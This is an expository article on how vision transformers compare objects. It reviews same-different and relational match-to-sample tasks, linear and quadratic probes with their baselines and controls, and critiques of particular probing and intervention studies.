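# How Vision Transformers Compare Objects: Evidence from Linear Probes, Attention Maps and Interventions

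## Vision transformers and tasks that require comparing two objects

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built it to classify images by assigning each one a label. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, now also use a ViT to process the images.

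Many questions about an image, such as whether two cups match or which of two boxes is larger, require comparing two separate parts of it. A network trained to name objects will not necessarily be able to do this, and for some years the evidence suggested that an older type of network could not.

### One image through the network

An image of 224 by 224 pixels might show two identical red circles, one on the left and one on the right, each 64 pixels wide, on a white background. The standard model ViT-B/16 ("B" for the base size, 16 for the patch width in pixels) cuts this image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of width P. The square around each circle covers 16 patches if it lines up with the grid and up to 25 if it does not, so no patch contains a whole circle.

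Each patch consists of 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in all. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector called the patch token, which also has 768 entries in ViT-B/16. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. Without it, the network would have no information about where a patch came from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the embeddings no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start, but found that they reflected it after training, with neighbouring patches having similar embeddings.

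The model then adds one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), to the front of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any part of the image and starts out the same for every image. The resulting 197 tokens pass through twelve layers.

A layer has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network, transforms each token by itself. Neither step overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was already there:

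$$z' = z + \mathrm{attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(z')$$

The model also rescales each vector before each step, which the formula leaves out. The running sum is called the token's residual stream. In 2021 Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested the effect of the additions by training ViTs without them in one layer. The representations before and after that layer were then very different, and when the layer was in the middle of the network, performance fell by 4%. After the last layer, a classifier takes the CLS token's vector as input and outputs the answer. For a two-object task, researchers replace the original classifier with one that has two outputs, such as "same" and "different", and usually fine-tune the whole network, which means training it further on the task.

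### How attention connects two places

In each layer every token's vector passes through three learned matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value. A token's query determines which other tokens it reads from. Its key determines which tokens read from it, and its value is the content they copy when they do. Stack the queries of all 197 tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys as the rows of K. The attention weights are then

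$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where d is the length of a query or key. The entry in row i and column j is the weight with which token i reads from token j. It starts as the dot product of i's query and j's key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so that the weights in a row are positive and add up to one. Token i receives the average of all the values, weighted by its row.

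The division by √d comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer for machine translation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In ViT-B/16, d = 64, so unscaled scores would typically be around 8 in size, and a softmax over scores that large puts nearly all the weight on very few tokens. Vaswani et al. suspected that this makes the gradients too small to learn from, so they scaled the scores down. Each layer of ViT-B/16 has twelve attention heads that do this calculation in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so one can read from neighbouring patches while another reads from across the image.

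Every part of the network except attention processes one token at a time. Without attention in any of the twelve layers, the token for a patch in the left circle would still change from layer to layer, but it would depend only on that patch and its position, and the CLS token would be identical for every image. So any information that a token on the left contains about the object on the right must have come through attention. It can come directly, when a head copies it from the right circle to the left one. Alternatively, the CLS token or a background token can receive information from both circles, and the comparison can happen there.

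This is also the main difference from a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older type of model that slides small filters over the image. A unit in an early layer of a CNN responds only to a small neighbourhood, so the network can combine information from two distant objects only in its deeper layers. In the large ViTs that Raghu and colleagues examined, some heads in the lowest layers attended to distant patches, while others attended locally.

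### What makes a question relational

A relational comparison is a judgment that depends on two or more regions jointly, so no single region is enough to make it. For example, the two circles are the same. Replacing the right circle with a blue triangle makes the objects different, even though the left circle hasn't changed. If the left circle is then replaced with a blue triangle too, the objects are the same again. If a data set pairs every object equally often with a copy of itself and with a different object, a classifier that sees only one object in each pair will be right half the time, which is chance. Matthew Ricci, one of the researchers who made the task prominent in machine learning, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that whether two objects are the same is about the simplest question one can ask about an image without asking about its features.

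Four comparison tasks recur in the research.

In the same-different task, the model decides whether two objects match in every property the experiment's designer treats as relevant. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) uses objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours, and counts two objects as the same only if they share both shape and colour. Other experiments require the objects to match pixel by pixel.

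Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) adds a second level of comparison, because the model has to compare the results of two comparisons. Lepori and colleagues show the model four objects in two pairs, and it decides whether the pairs exhibit the same relation. Two matching circles and two matching squares count as "same". Two mismatched pairs also count as "same", since both exhibit the relation "different". The answer is "different" only when one pair matches and the other doesn't, so the model needs both pairs to determine the answer. Children under six struggle with this task.

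The same name also refers to a rather different test. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two sample images with a made-up label and asked which of two other images should get the same label. One candidate repeated the samples' pattern (such as small-large-small) with new objects, and the other reused the samples' objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4 chose the image with the same pattern in 100% of trials, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 32%. Neither candidate is objectively correct, so these percentages measure a preference and aren't comparable to accuracy on the four-object task.

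Judging which of two objects is larger is a relational task, but the size of one object alone helps predict the answer. Suppose sizes run from 1 to 10 and the two objects are never the same size. An object of size 10 is then always the larger one, and a guesser who sees only one object and says "larger" whenever its size is 6 or more, and "smaller" otherwise, will be right 78% of the time. An accuracy of 78% on such a data set would therefore not be evidence that a model compares the two objects.

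The last task is to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Two plain red patches may come from the same circle or from different circles. Their contents can be the same in either case, so the answer depends on the arrangement of everything between and around them.

Counting resembles these tasks because it requires information from the whole image, since one more object anywhere changes the total. Lepori and colleagues point out a closer similarity, which is that counting the plates on a table requires recognizing each of them as the same kind of thing. But counting is easier in one way, because a model can add up the objects in each region without comparing regions. Counting experiments are therefore more direct evidence of whether a model gathers information from several regions than of whether it compares them.

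### From failure to generalization

In 2011, François Fleuret and colleagues published the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems that involve deciding whether simple black outlines follow an abstract rule. People learned the rules from a few examples. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) reported that feedforward networks such as CNNs have difficulty learning relations that birds and even insects recognize easily.

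In a companion paper, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers, Ricci, Kim and Serre, trained nine CNNs on every SVRT problem. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial arrangement. The spatial group includes the test's closest problem to a size comparison, in which the largest of three shapes is in the middle. Because the problems also differed in what their images looked like, the team built a more controlled test that used the same images with two sets of labels. One set marked whether two small patterns were side by side or one above the other, and the other marked whether they matched. The CNN learned the spatial rule almost at once in every run. On the matching rule, more than half the runs never rose above chance once the image was wider than 60 pixels, even after 20 million training images.

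Judging an arrangement is relational too, because it depends on where both patterns are. The CNNs could relate two regions, but they lacked an efficient way to match arbitrary content across them. Ricci and colleagues suspected that they were learning a separate template for each possible pair of positions. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) observed in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that later writers often cited the result more broadly, as evidence that feedforward networks cannot learn same-different relations at all.

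The broad claim did not last. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reports that by 2019 CNNs that had first learned to classify photographs had passed 95% on four SVRT problems, although this took 400,000 training images. On one of these problems, no CNN had scored significantly above chance in 2018. Besides being larger, the newer networks were pretrained, meaning they were trained on a general task before the task of interest. A few pretraining methods recur in work on ViTs. Supervised ImageNet training teaches a network to assign human-made category labels to photographs. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. DINO uses no labels and trains a network so that its output for one crop of a picture matches the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for another crop. Its successors,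 DINOv2 and DINOv3, add patch-level training and use far more data. Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) gave pretraining a harder test by fine-tuning networks on one kind of object and testing them on others. They used 64-pixel objects on 224-pixel images, like the two circles above. A ViT with CLIP pretraining, fine-tuned on black squiggles, scored 99.6% on new squiggles, 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on textured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects. On rendered 3D scenes, where two copies of an object never match pixel for pixel, CLIP-pretrained ViTs reached 80 to 90%. These figures are medians of five runs, and one of the squiggle-trained model's five runs did much worse. Transfer also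 worked mostly in one direction. The same pretrained ViT, fine-tuned on photographs instead, scored 50.0% on squiggles, which is chance. ViTs and CNNs trained on squiggles from scratch also stayed at chance, as in 2018.

It would be easy to conclude that a network needs attention or huge pretraining sets to learn sameness. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, showed that it needs neither. They took small CNNs like those of 2018 and changed only the training algorithm, to one that looks for starting weights from which a single step of learning on a few examples solves a new version of the task. A six-layer CNN trained this way reached about 95% or more on seven of ten kinds of shape when that kind was missing from its training. (The method gives the network four to ten labelled examples to adjust to before it answers,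 a help that an ordinary test does not offer.)

### Why accuracy leaves the method open

A network that scores 99% on new objects has learned something general, but the score does not show what. As Lepori and colleagues note, very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. For example, one group used the Fourier spectrum of each image, in which a repeated shape leaves characteristic peaks, to solve many of the same-different problems in SVRT with 20 training images. A classifier that works from those peaks can answer correctly without locating or comparing two objects.

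Tartaglini and colleagues found a subtler case in their own models. In their data set of textured shapes, different objects always differed in colour, texture and shape, so comparing colour alone was enough. A ViT trained from scratch on this data was 92.9% accurate. When the researchers removed the colour, its accuracy fell to 66.2%, and it classified 86% of pairs that shared only a colour as "same". The CLIP-pretrained ViT had a perfect score on the same data, yet it classified 89% of pairs as "same" when they matched in colour and texture but not in shape. After fine-tuning on shapes masked in plain gray, it did so for only 2% of these pairs and again had a perfect score on the corresponding test set.

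Better test images can expose this kind of shortcut if someone has thought of it. They cannot show at which layer a comparison takes place or what it operates on, so Lepori and colleagues traced same-different judgments inside fine-tuned ViTs. Such work has to answer three questions. The first is whether the information needed for the comparison is present in the model's vectors at a given layer. Researchers test this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations of a frozen network. The second is which image regions the model attends to. Attention maps, the rows of A drawn over the image, show this for each head. The third is whether the model uses the information. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. A successful probe does not answer the third question, because it may rely on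 information that no later layer uses.

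## What a linear probe shows about each layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from a layer's vectors, or a linear regressor if the property is a number. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because probes measure the model without affecting it.

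### Fitting a probe at every layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layers of ViT-B/16 a patch token reveals the colour of the circle it belongs to. The researcher runs a few thousand labelled images through the frozen network and stores the token's vector at 13 points, once before the first layer and once after each of the twelve. For each point they fit a separate probe,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

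where h_k is the vector after layer k and p holds one probability for each possible colour. Training adjusts only W and b. The researcher then tests each probe on images that played no part in its training and plots the 13 scores against depth. For a yes-or-no property, a single weight vector w is enough, so a probe on a 768-entry token has only 769 parameters. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, which means that a low score cannot result from training that got stuck in a local minimum.

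For ResNet-50, a CNN that sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories, a linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. It rose only once from one block to the next, by one percentage point.

Alain and Bengio explain that a probe measures how easy information is to extract. A layer can make information about the image easier to extract, but it cannot add any, because it computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which Z has no more information about X than Y does if Z depends on X only through Y. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

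In a ViT, the inequality holds for all of a layer's tokens together, but a single token can gain information because attention copies content into it from other tokens. If the probe's score for one token rises across layers, either the token has received new content or content it already held has changed into a form that a linear probe can read more easily. The score alone does not distinguish between the two.

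### Choosing the input

A probe on the CLS token tests whether the network has gathered a property into the vector it uses to produce its answer, while a probe on one patch token tests whether the property is available at that place. The two probes can give opposite results at the same layer. Raghu and colleagues trained probes to predict an image's ImageNet category from each token separately. In a standard ViT, the CLS token in the last layer contained the category, but the patch tokens did poorly even in the last layers, probably because their content stays tied to their own part of the image. In a ViT trained to classify from the average of its patch tokens, a single patch token in the last layer did about as well as all of them pooled.

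Researchers often average the tokens over an object or over the whole image. For a linear probe this has a consequence that is easy to miss:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot h_i + b\right)$$

A linear probe's output for the average of the tokens is the average of its outputs for the separate tokens. This works well for a property such as how much red there is. But the probe cannot detect that two tokens have a certain combination of contents unless some token already represents that combination.

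Joining all 196 patch tokens into a single vector would avoid averaging, but the vector would have 150,528 entries, as many as the image has pixel values, and a probe that large can easily fit chance patterns in its training images. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with a CNN whose early layers have a few million features. They dealt with it by keeping a random subset of the features or averaging over positions.

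### What high and low scores mean

If a probe predicts a property well on new images, and better than suitable controls, the property is linearly decodable at that layer, meaning that someone with labelled examples can estimate it from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Later layers could also use such a sum, since queries, keys and values are linear maps of a token's (rescaled) vector. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes this argument for linear probes, and adds that they support no conclusion about how the information affects anything else the network does.

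A low score is weaker evidence, because a layer can contain information that the probe misses. For example, if half of the circles in a data set are red, one entry of the token might be +1 for half of the red circles, −1 for the other half and 0 for every circle that isn't red. The square of this entry shows exactly which circles are red, but a linear probe that has only this entry to work with will give it a weight of zero and stay at chance. The information may also be spread thinly over many tokens, so that a probe on any one of them does badly.

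A probe may also miss information because it was trained on the wrong examples. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* studies 25 pretrained ViTs using probes that classify each patch of a photograph as part of the main object (the figure) or the background (the ground). The researchers tested these probes, without retraining, on artificial images of vertical columns in which the symmetrical columns counted as figure. The probe for the large DINOv2 model was right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. A new probe trained on such images was right 82% of the time. The model's tokens therefore did contain information about symmetry, but the direction that separates objects from backgrounds in photographs barely captured it.

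### Why raw accuracy misleads

The simplest control is the majority-class baseline. If 66% of patches contain no boundary, always answering "no boundary" is 66% accurate without any input. A patch's position can provide a stronger baseline, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In the figure-ground experiment, a rule that used only position was right 79.8% of the time. The trained models' probes scored 95.8 to 98.2%, so the gain to explain is the roughly 16 to 18 points above the position rule rather than the 46 to 48 points above chance.

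A linear probe can score well even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio fit probes to a small, untrained CNN for handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% on the raw images to 2% after layers with random weights, and most of the improvement came from the first nonlinear step. Because random nonlinear features can help a linear classifier, researchers fit the same probes to a randomly initialized copy of the model and attribute only the difference in scores to training.

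The probe itself can also learn too much. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with labels that mean nothing. Their probes predicted the part of speech of English words from the vectors of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept its tag wherever it appeared. No fact about grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as

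$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP could have got most of its score by memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy, to 97.2%, and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual method for limiting such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

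The layer that looks best can also depend on whether one compares accuracy or selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the random labels in this kind of control. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the control rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure includes the effort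 of learning the labels as well as the final errors, and it removes the need to tune the probe until it is selective.

Image patches have no vocabulary, so Hewitt and Liang's method does not carry over directly. The nearest equivalent of a word's identity is probably a patch's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) built two position-based controls for a language model's successive reasoning steps, and both would work for patches. The first would give each of the 196 grid positions a fixed random label, which a probe could learn only by reading the position. The second would shuffle the real labels among patches at the same position in different images. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only what is typical of each position, so any additional accuracy from a probe trained on the real labels must come from the content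 of the image.

High selectivity does not seem enough to show that a representation encodes a property, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, takes it as a sign of this. Training a probe on random labels shows whether it could have memorized its answers, but not whether it relies on another feature that usually accompanies the property. Testing for that requires images in which the feature and the property don't occur together. In the figure-ground experiment, probes on early layers did better than chance on ordinary photographs but fell to around chance on images with controlled cues. The choice of controlled images also matters. When the researchers filled object and background with random textures, a crude rule that was given the outlines of the regions and chose between them by area was still right 94% of the time, more often than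 several of the probes. On random shapes whose sizes the researchers had varied to defeat such rules, the area rule was right 66% of the time, while the probe for the strongest model, a large BEiT-3, was right 98.6% of the time.

Researchers can also compare the linear probe with a larger probe, such as an MLP. If the MLP does clearly better on new images, and a control task rules out memorization, the layer has information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Equal accuracy suggests that a weighted sum is enough. An MLP can represent any linear function, so if it does worse, it has overfitted, and the comparison is weak evidence about the layer.

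### Boundaries and depth in ViT-B/16

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) applied several of these tools to a ViT-B/16 trained only with supervision on ImageNet. The first set of probes predicted whether a patch contains part of a boundary that most human annotators had marked. The second set used indoor scenes and predicted the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in a patch, scaled so that 1 means 10 metres. Each probe took a single patch token as input.

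The main score for boundaries is average precision. The probe ranks all patches by how likely they are to contain a boundary. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of patches so far that contain a boundary, and recall is the share of all boundary patches found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.34 here because 34% of the test patches contain a boundary. The score for depth is mean absolute error, where lower is better.

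| Layer | Boundary precision (average) | Same, random weights | Boundary accuracy | Depth error | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 44.5% | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 78.6% | 0.1076 | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0.0887 | 0.1112 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 79.3% | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 79.7% | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 77.0% | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
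| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 66.3% | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

(Layer 0 is the input to the first layer. Dashes mark values that the study does not list.)

Sanghavi did not rely on accuracy because it understates how well the probe ranks patches. At layer 12 the probe is 66.3% accurate, about the same as always answering "no boundary". At layer 0 it is much less accurate than that, because it labels most patches as boundaries. But the probe's average precision shows that it ranks patches better than chance at both layers.

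In the random-weights columns, an untrained ViT reaches 0.60 on boundaries, compared with 0.34 for a random ranking, so training explains the remaining 0.23 at layer 5. The untrained model's score rises from 0.392 to 0.597 by layer 3, although Sanghavi describes this baseline as flat. The rise is likely because contrast within a patch is a nonlinear function of its pixels, and random nonlinear layers make some of it available to a linear probe, as Alain and Bengio's digit network suggests.

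The probe's best depth error is 0.0875, or 87.5 centimetres on average, compared with about 0.107 for the random network. The study reports this as a 23% improvement, but 0.0875 is only 18% below 0.107. It attributes the random network's success to position, since the lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer surfaces. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it with a baseline that guesses the typical depth for each place in the grid.

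The study's table does not support its central claim, which is that depth peaks two to three layers later than boundaries (at layer 8 instead of layer 5) because judging distance requires information from the whole image. Depth error is 0.0875 at both layers, so any difference is no more than a millimetre. The order also differs for the study's MLP probes, which did best on boundaries at layers 6 and 7 and on depth at layer 6. Depth decoding may still improve later than boundary decoding, but by a shorter delay. By layer 3, boundary decoding had made 96% of its eventual gain and depth decoding only 20%, though depth reached 95% one layer later. But each score comes from a single fitted probe, so it is unclear how much of a difference between neighbouring layers would remain in a second run.

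Sanghavi also reports that both signals "collapse" at the final layer. That description fits boundaries, where the trained model is barely ahead of the random one by then, but depth error rises only to 0.0992, which is still better than at layer 3. Sanghavi attributes the collapse to the last layer discarding spatial detail in order to classify. However, the classifier reads only the CLS token, so the model never uses the patch tokens that come out of layer 12, and training did not directly push them to keep information. A poor score there is therefore weak evidence about what the model discards from the vectors it does use.

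### What removing the probe's direction showed

Sanghavi removed each token's component along the depth probe's weight vector w, which raised the probe's error by 49 to 165%, depending on the layer. The abstract presents this increase as causal evidence.

The rise in error after removing a token's component along w follows almost entirely from the definition of the probe, whose output is w · h + b. Without that component, the first term is zero and the probe outputs the same number b for every patch of every image, so the error had to rise. The size of the rise depends on how far b is from typical depths, so the variation between layers doesn't mean much either. The small increase at layer 6 could result from a value of b closer to the average depth, rather than from depth being spread over several directions there, as Sanghavi tentatively suggests. The formula also predicts the smooth rise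 in error that the study offers as an answer to the charge of circularity, because removing the component gradually shrinks the first term in proportion.

As a comparison, the study removed ten random directions and reports that the error changed by less than 1%, but its table shows increases of about 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6. Small changes would be expected whatever w represents, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to w, so removing it hardly affects w · h.

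The experiment measured the probe's error but not the image classifier's output, so it doesn't show whether the classifier uses depth. Sanghavi acknowledges this in the list of limitations.

A second experiment exchanged the depth component between two images at one layer and measured how much of the effect the depth probes detected at later layers. After an exchange at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After an exchange at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. That may be right, but the drop could also occur because each layer's probe has its own weight vector. If the vectors for layers 8 and 12 point in different directions, the probe at layer 12 will detect only part of the exchange, even if the layers in between leave the exchanged component unchanged.

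### Where in the network the information lies

Alain and Bengio's probes of ResNet-50 improved all the way to the last layer, but they predicted the same categories that the network had learned to output. For other properties, the last layer is often not the best. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, decoding typically peaked around the middle of the network and in some models declined afterwards. *Perception Encoder* (2025) found something similar in a large ViT trained to match images with text. The ViT's last-layer tokens still contained information about the main objects but had lost their spatial coherence. The paper gives this as the reason the layer performed poorly on tasks that require a prediction for each part of an image.

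The layer where the decline starts seems to depend on the images. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed pretrained ViTs on a range of image classification benchmarks. They attribute the worse performance of deeper layers mainly to the difference between the pretraining data and the new data. On this account, the last layers have specialized in the kind of image and label that the network was trained on, so a probe for something else works better on earlier layers.

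But a single layer may not contain all the information a task requires. In *Beyond the final layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that takes in the representations from all layers at once and learns how much weight to give each. Across 20 data sets and several pretrained models, it consistently outperformed standard linear probes, and intermediate layers helped most on tasks unlike the pretraining data. They conclude that task-relevant information is spread across the network rather than confined to the last layers. Their probe is larger than a linear one, which could account for some of the gain but would not alone explain why the benefit of intermediate layers depends on the task.

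Because layers only add to the residual stream, a property that a linear probe can read at layer 5 is often still readable at layer 8. In Sanghavi's table, boundary decoding stays above 0.80 from layer 3 to layer 8. On a plateau like this, the layer with the highest score is a poor guide to where the network computes the property.

Results also depend on where within a layer the probe is applied. Most probes take the residual stream at the end of a layer, but Odonnat and colleagues got better results from the activations inside the MLP when the new images differed strongly from the pretraining data, and from the normalized output of the attention step when they differed little. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends the comparison to language models and finds that choosing layer and module together improves results substantially more than choosing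 the best layer of the residual stream. But part of the MLP's advantage could come from the probe. In ViT-B/16 the activations inside the MLP have 3,072 entries, four times as many as the residual stream, so a linear probe on them has four times as many weights to fit to its training data.

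## Probing for a relation rather than a property

Researchers use pairwise probes to look for relations between objects in a network's vectors, such as whether two objects match or which is larger, rather than properties of a single patch, such as whether it contains a boundary. These probes take two tokens (or the averages over two regions) and predict a relation between them. The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe matters more for relations than for single properties, because a linear probe can compute some relations, but not others, from separate descriptions of the two objects.

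### Sameness requires a product

Suppose each of two objects has one binary feature, 1 for red and 0 for blue, and call the two values x and y. A linear probe computes the score ux + vy + b and predicts "same" when the score is positive. To be right about blue–blue, red–red, red–blue and blue–red, in that order, it needs

$$b > 0, \qquad u + v + b > 0, \qquad u + b < 0, \qquad v + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives u + v + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. Multiplying the two colour values does work. If red is +1 and blue is −1, then xy is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they don't.

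A linear rule can still get three of the four cases right, for example by predicting "same" only when both objects are red. If all four cases are equally common, the best-fitting linear probe gives both features a weight of zero and performs at chance, but a slight imbalance in the training sample can make it learn such a rule. So in this simple setting, even 75% accuracy is no evidence that the vectors contain the comparison.

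The argument also holds for more than one feature. Let the score be f(first token) + g(second token), where f and g can be any functions. For two objects A and B, the scores of the matching pairs AA and BB add up to f(A) + f(B) + g(A) + g(B), and so do the scores of the mismatched pairs AB and BA. The score therefore can't be above the threshold for both matching pairs and below it for both mismatched ones.

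### "Larger than" is a subtraction

Size comparison is different. If a linear probe with weights w can read the size of each object from its own token, then

$$w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B$$

is positive exactly when A is larger. This is a linear function of the two tokens together, and it gives the right answer even if the network has never brought the two sizes into contact. A linear probe that predicts which object is larger therefore shows only that both sizes are available, whether "size" means the number of pixels or the physical size of the thing in the picture. (Judging whether two sizes are equal is harder. The squared difference a² − 2ab + b² contains the product ab, so a linear probe cannot compute it from a and b.)

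### What a successful probe implies

If a linear probe can read sameness from a model's vectors, the model has probably computed it already. The probe cannot match the two objects itself, so an earlier layer must have combined information from both and stored the result. A ViT fine-tuned on the same-different task must have sameness in linear form by its final layer to answer correctly, because the classifier is usually a single linear layer on the CLS token. The remaining question is where that form first appears. Lepori and colleagues looked for "same" in this form in their work on RMTS.

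Some networks store the relation less explicitly. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) offers a theory of this difference for MLPs, in which networks whose internal representations change a lot during training develop explicit representations of sameness and difference. These networks also learn the task from few examples and are largely unaffected by irrelevant perceptual details.

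A relation can also become linearly readable by accident. For two binary features, "different" is the logical operation XOR (exclusive or). *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a discussion of language models, considers the possibility that models represent XORs linearly as a side effect of some other useful computation. Random nonlinear layers could also make XORs linearly readable once attention has mixed two objects into one vector. An untrained copy of the model is therefore as useful a control for relations as it is for single properties.

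If only a quadratic probe succeeds, the probe may be making the comparison itself. When the two circles are run through the network in separate images, attention cannot connect them, so neither token contains information about the other circle. But if each token encodes its circle's colour, a probe that multiplies the two codes will still detect a match. Tokens from separate images would be a good baseline for any quadratic same-different probe, since only accuracy above that baseline could reflect an exchange of information inside the model.

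The usual reply is that attention multiplies tokens too. A head's score for tokens i and j is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = h_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, h_j$$

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A quadratic probe computes hᵢᵀW hⱼ, which has the same form, so a relation that it can decode is one that a head in the next layer could also compute. This is a good reason to prefer a quadratic probe to a large MLP. But the labels determine the probe's W, whereas the model's own training determines W_Q and W_K, and a head may compare something else entirely. A head in ViT-B/16 also has only 64 dimensions in which to make its comparison, while an unrestricted quadratic probe can use all 768.

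### Decoding whether two patches share an object

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to object membership. It defines IsSameObject(x, y) as the probability that two tokens x and y from the same layer belong to the same object, and compares several probes for it. In each probe's formula, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and b is a learned constant.

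The linear probe adds the two tokens' scores, with one row of weights W for both:

$$\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$$

The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies the tokens entry by entry and weights the products, so it needs only one weight per entry:

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, x_k\, y_k + b\Big)$$

The low-rank quadratic probe first projects each token onto a small number r of learned directions and then multiplies the projections:

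$$\sigma(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b), \qquad W_2 = S W_1$$

S has one sign, +1 or −1, for each direction. The signs make some products count for a match and others against it. Swapping x and y does not change the probe's output. In practice, Li and colleagues mostly trained a full symmetric matrix with a penalty that favours low rank.

Finally, a pointwise probe classifies each patch separately and compares the results:

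$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b), \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c y + b), \qquad \text{score} = p \cdot q$$

One version predicts the object's class, such as "car", and another its identity, such as "this car".

The training data came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined every object. Each photograph is divided into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches, and Li and colleagues drew 64 of them at random in each round of training. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

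On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It beat the diagonal version, which suggests that the information is spread over combinations of entries. It also beat the class probe, as it should if the tokens distinguish two objects of the same kind. The linear probe did much worse. By the argument above, if two patches come from each of two objects in one image, no sum of separate scores can classify every same-object and cross-object pair correctly, however the model stores membership. The linear probe's poor results are therefore not evidence that the model represents IsSameObject quadratically, although Li and colleagues treat them as such.

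| Model | Depth of best layer (0–1) | Accuracy at that layer | Points above the 72.6% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
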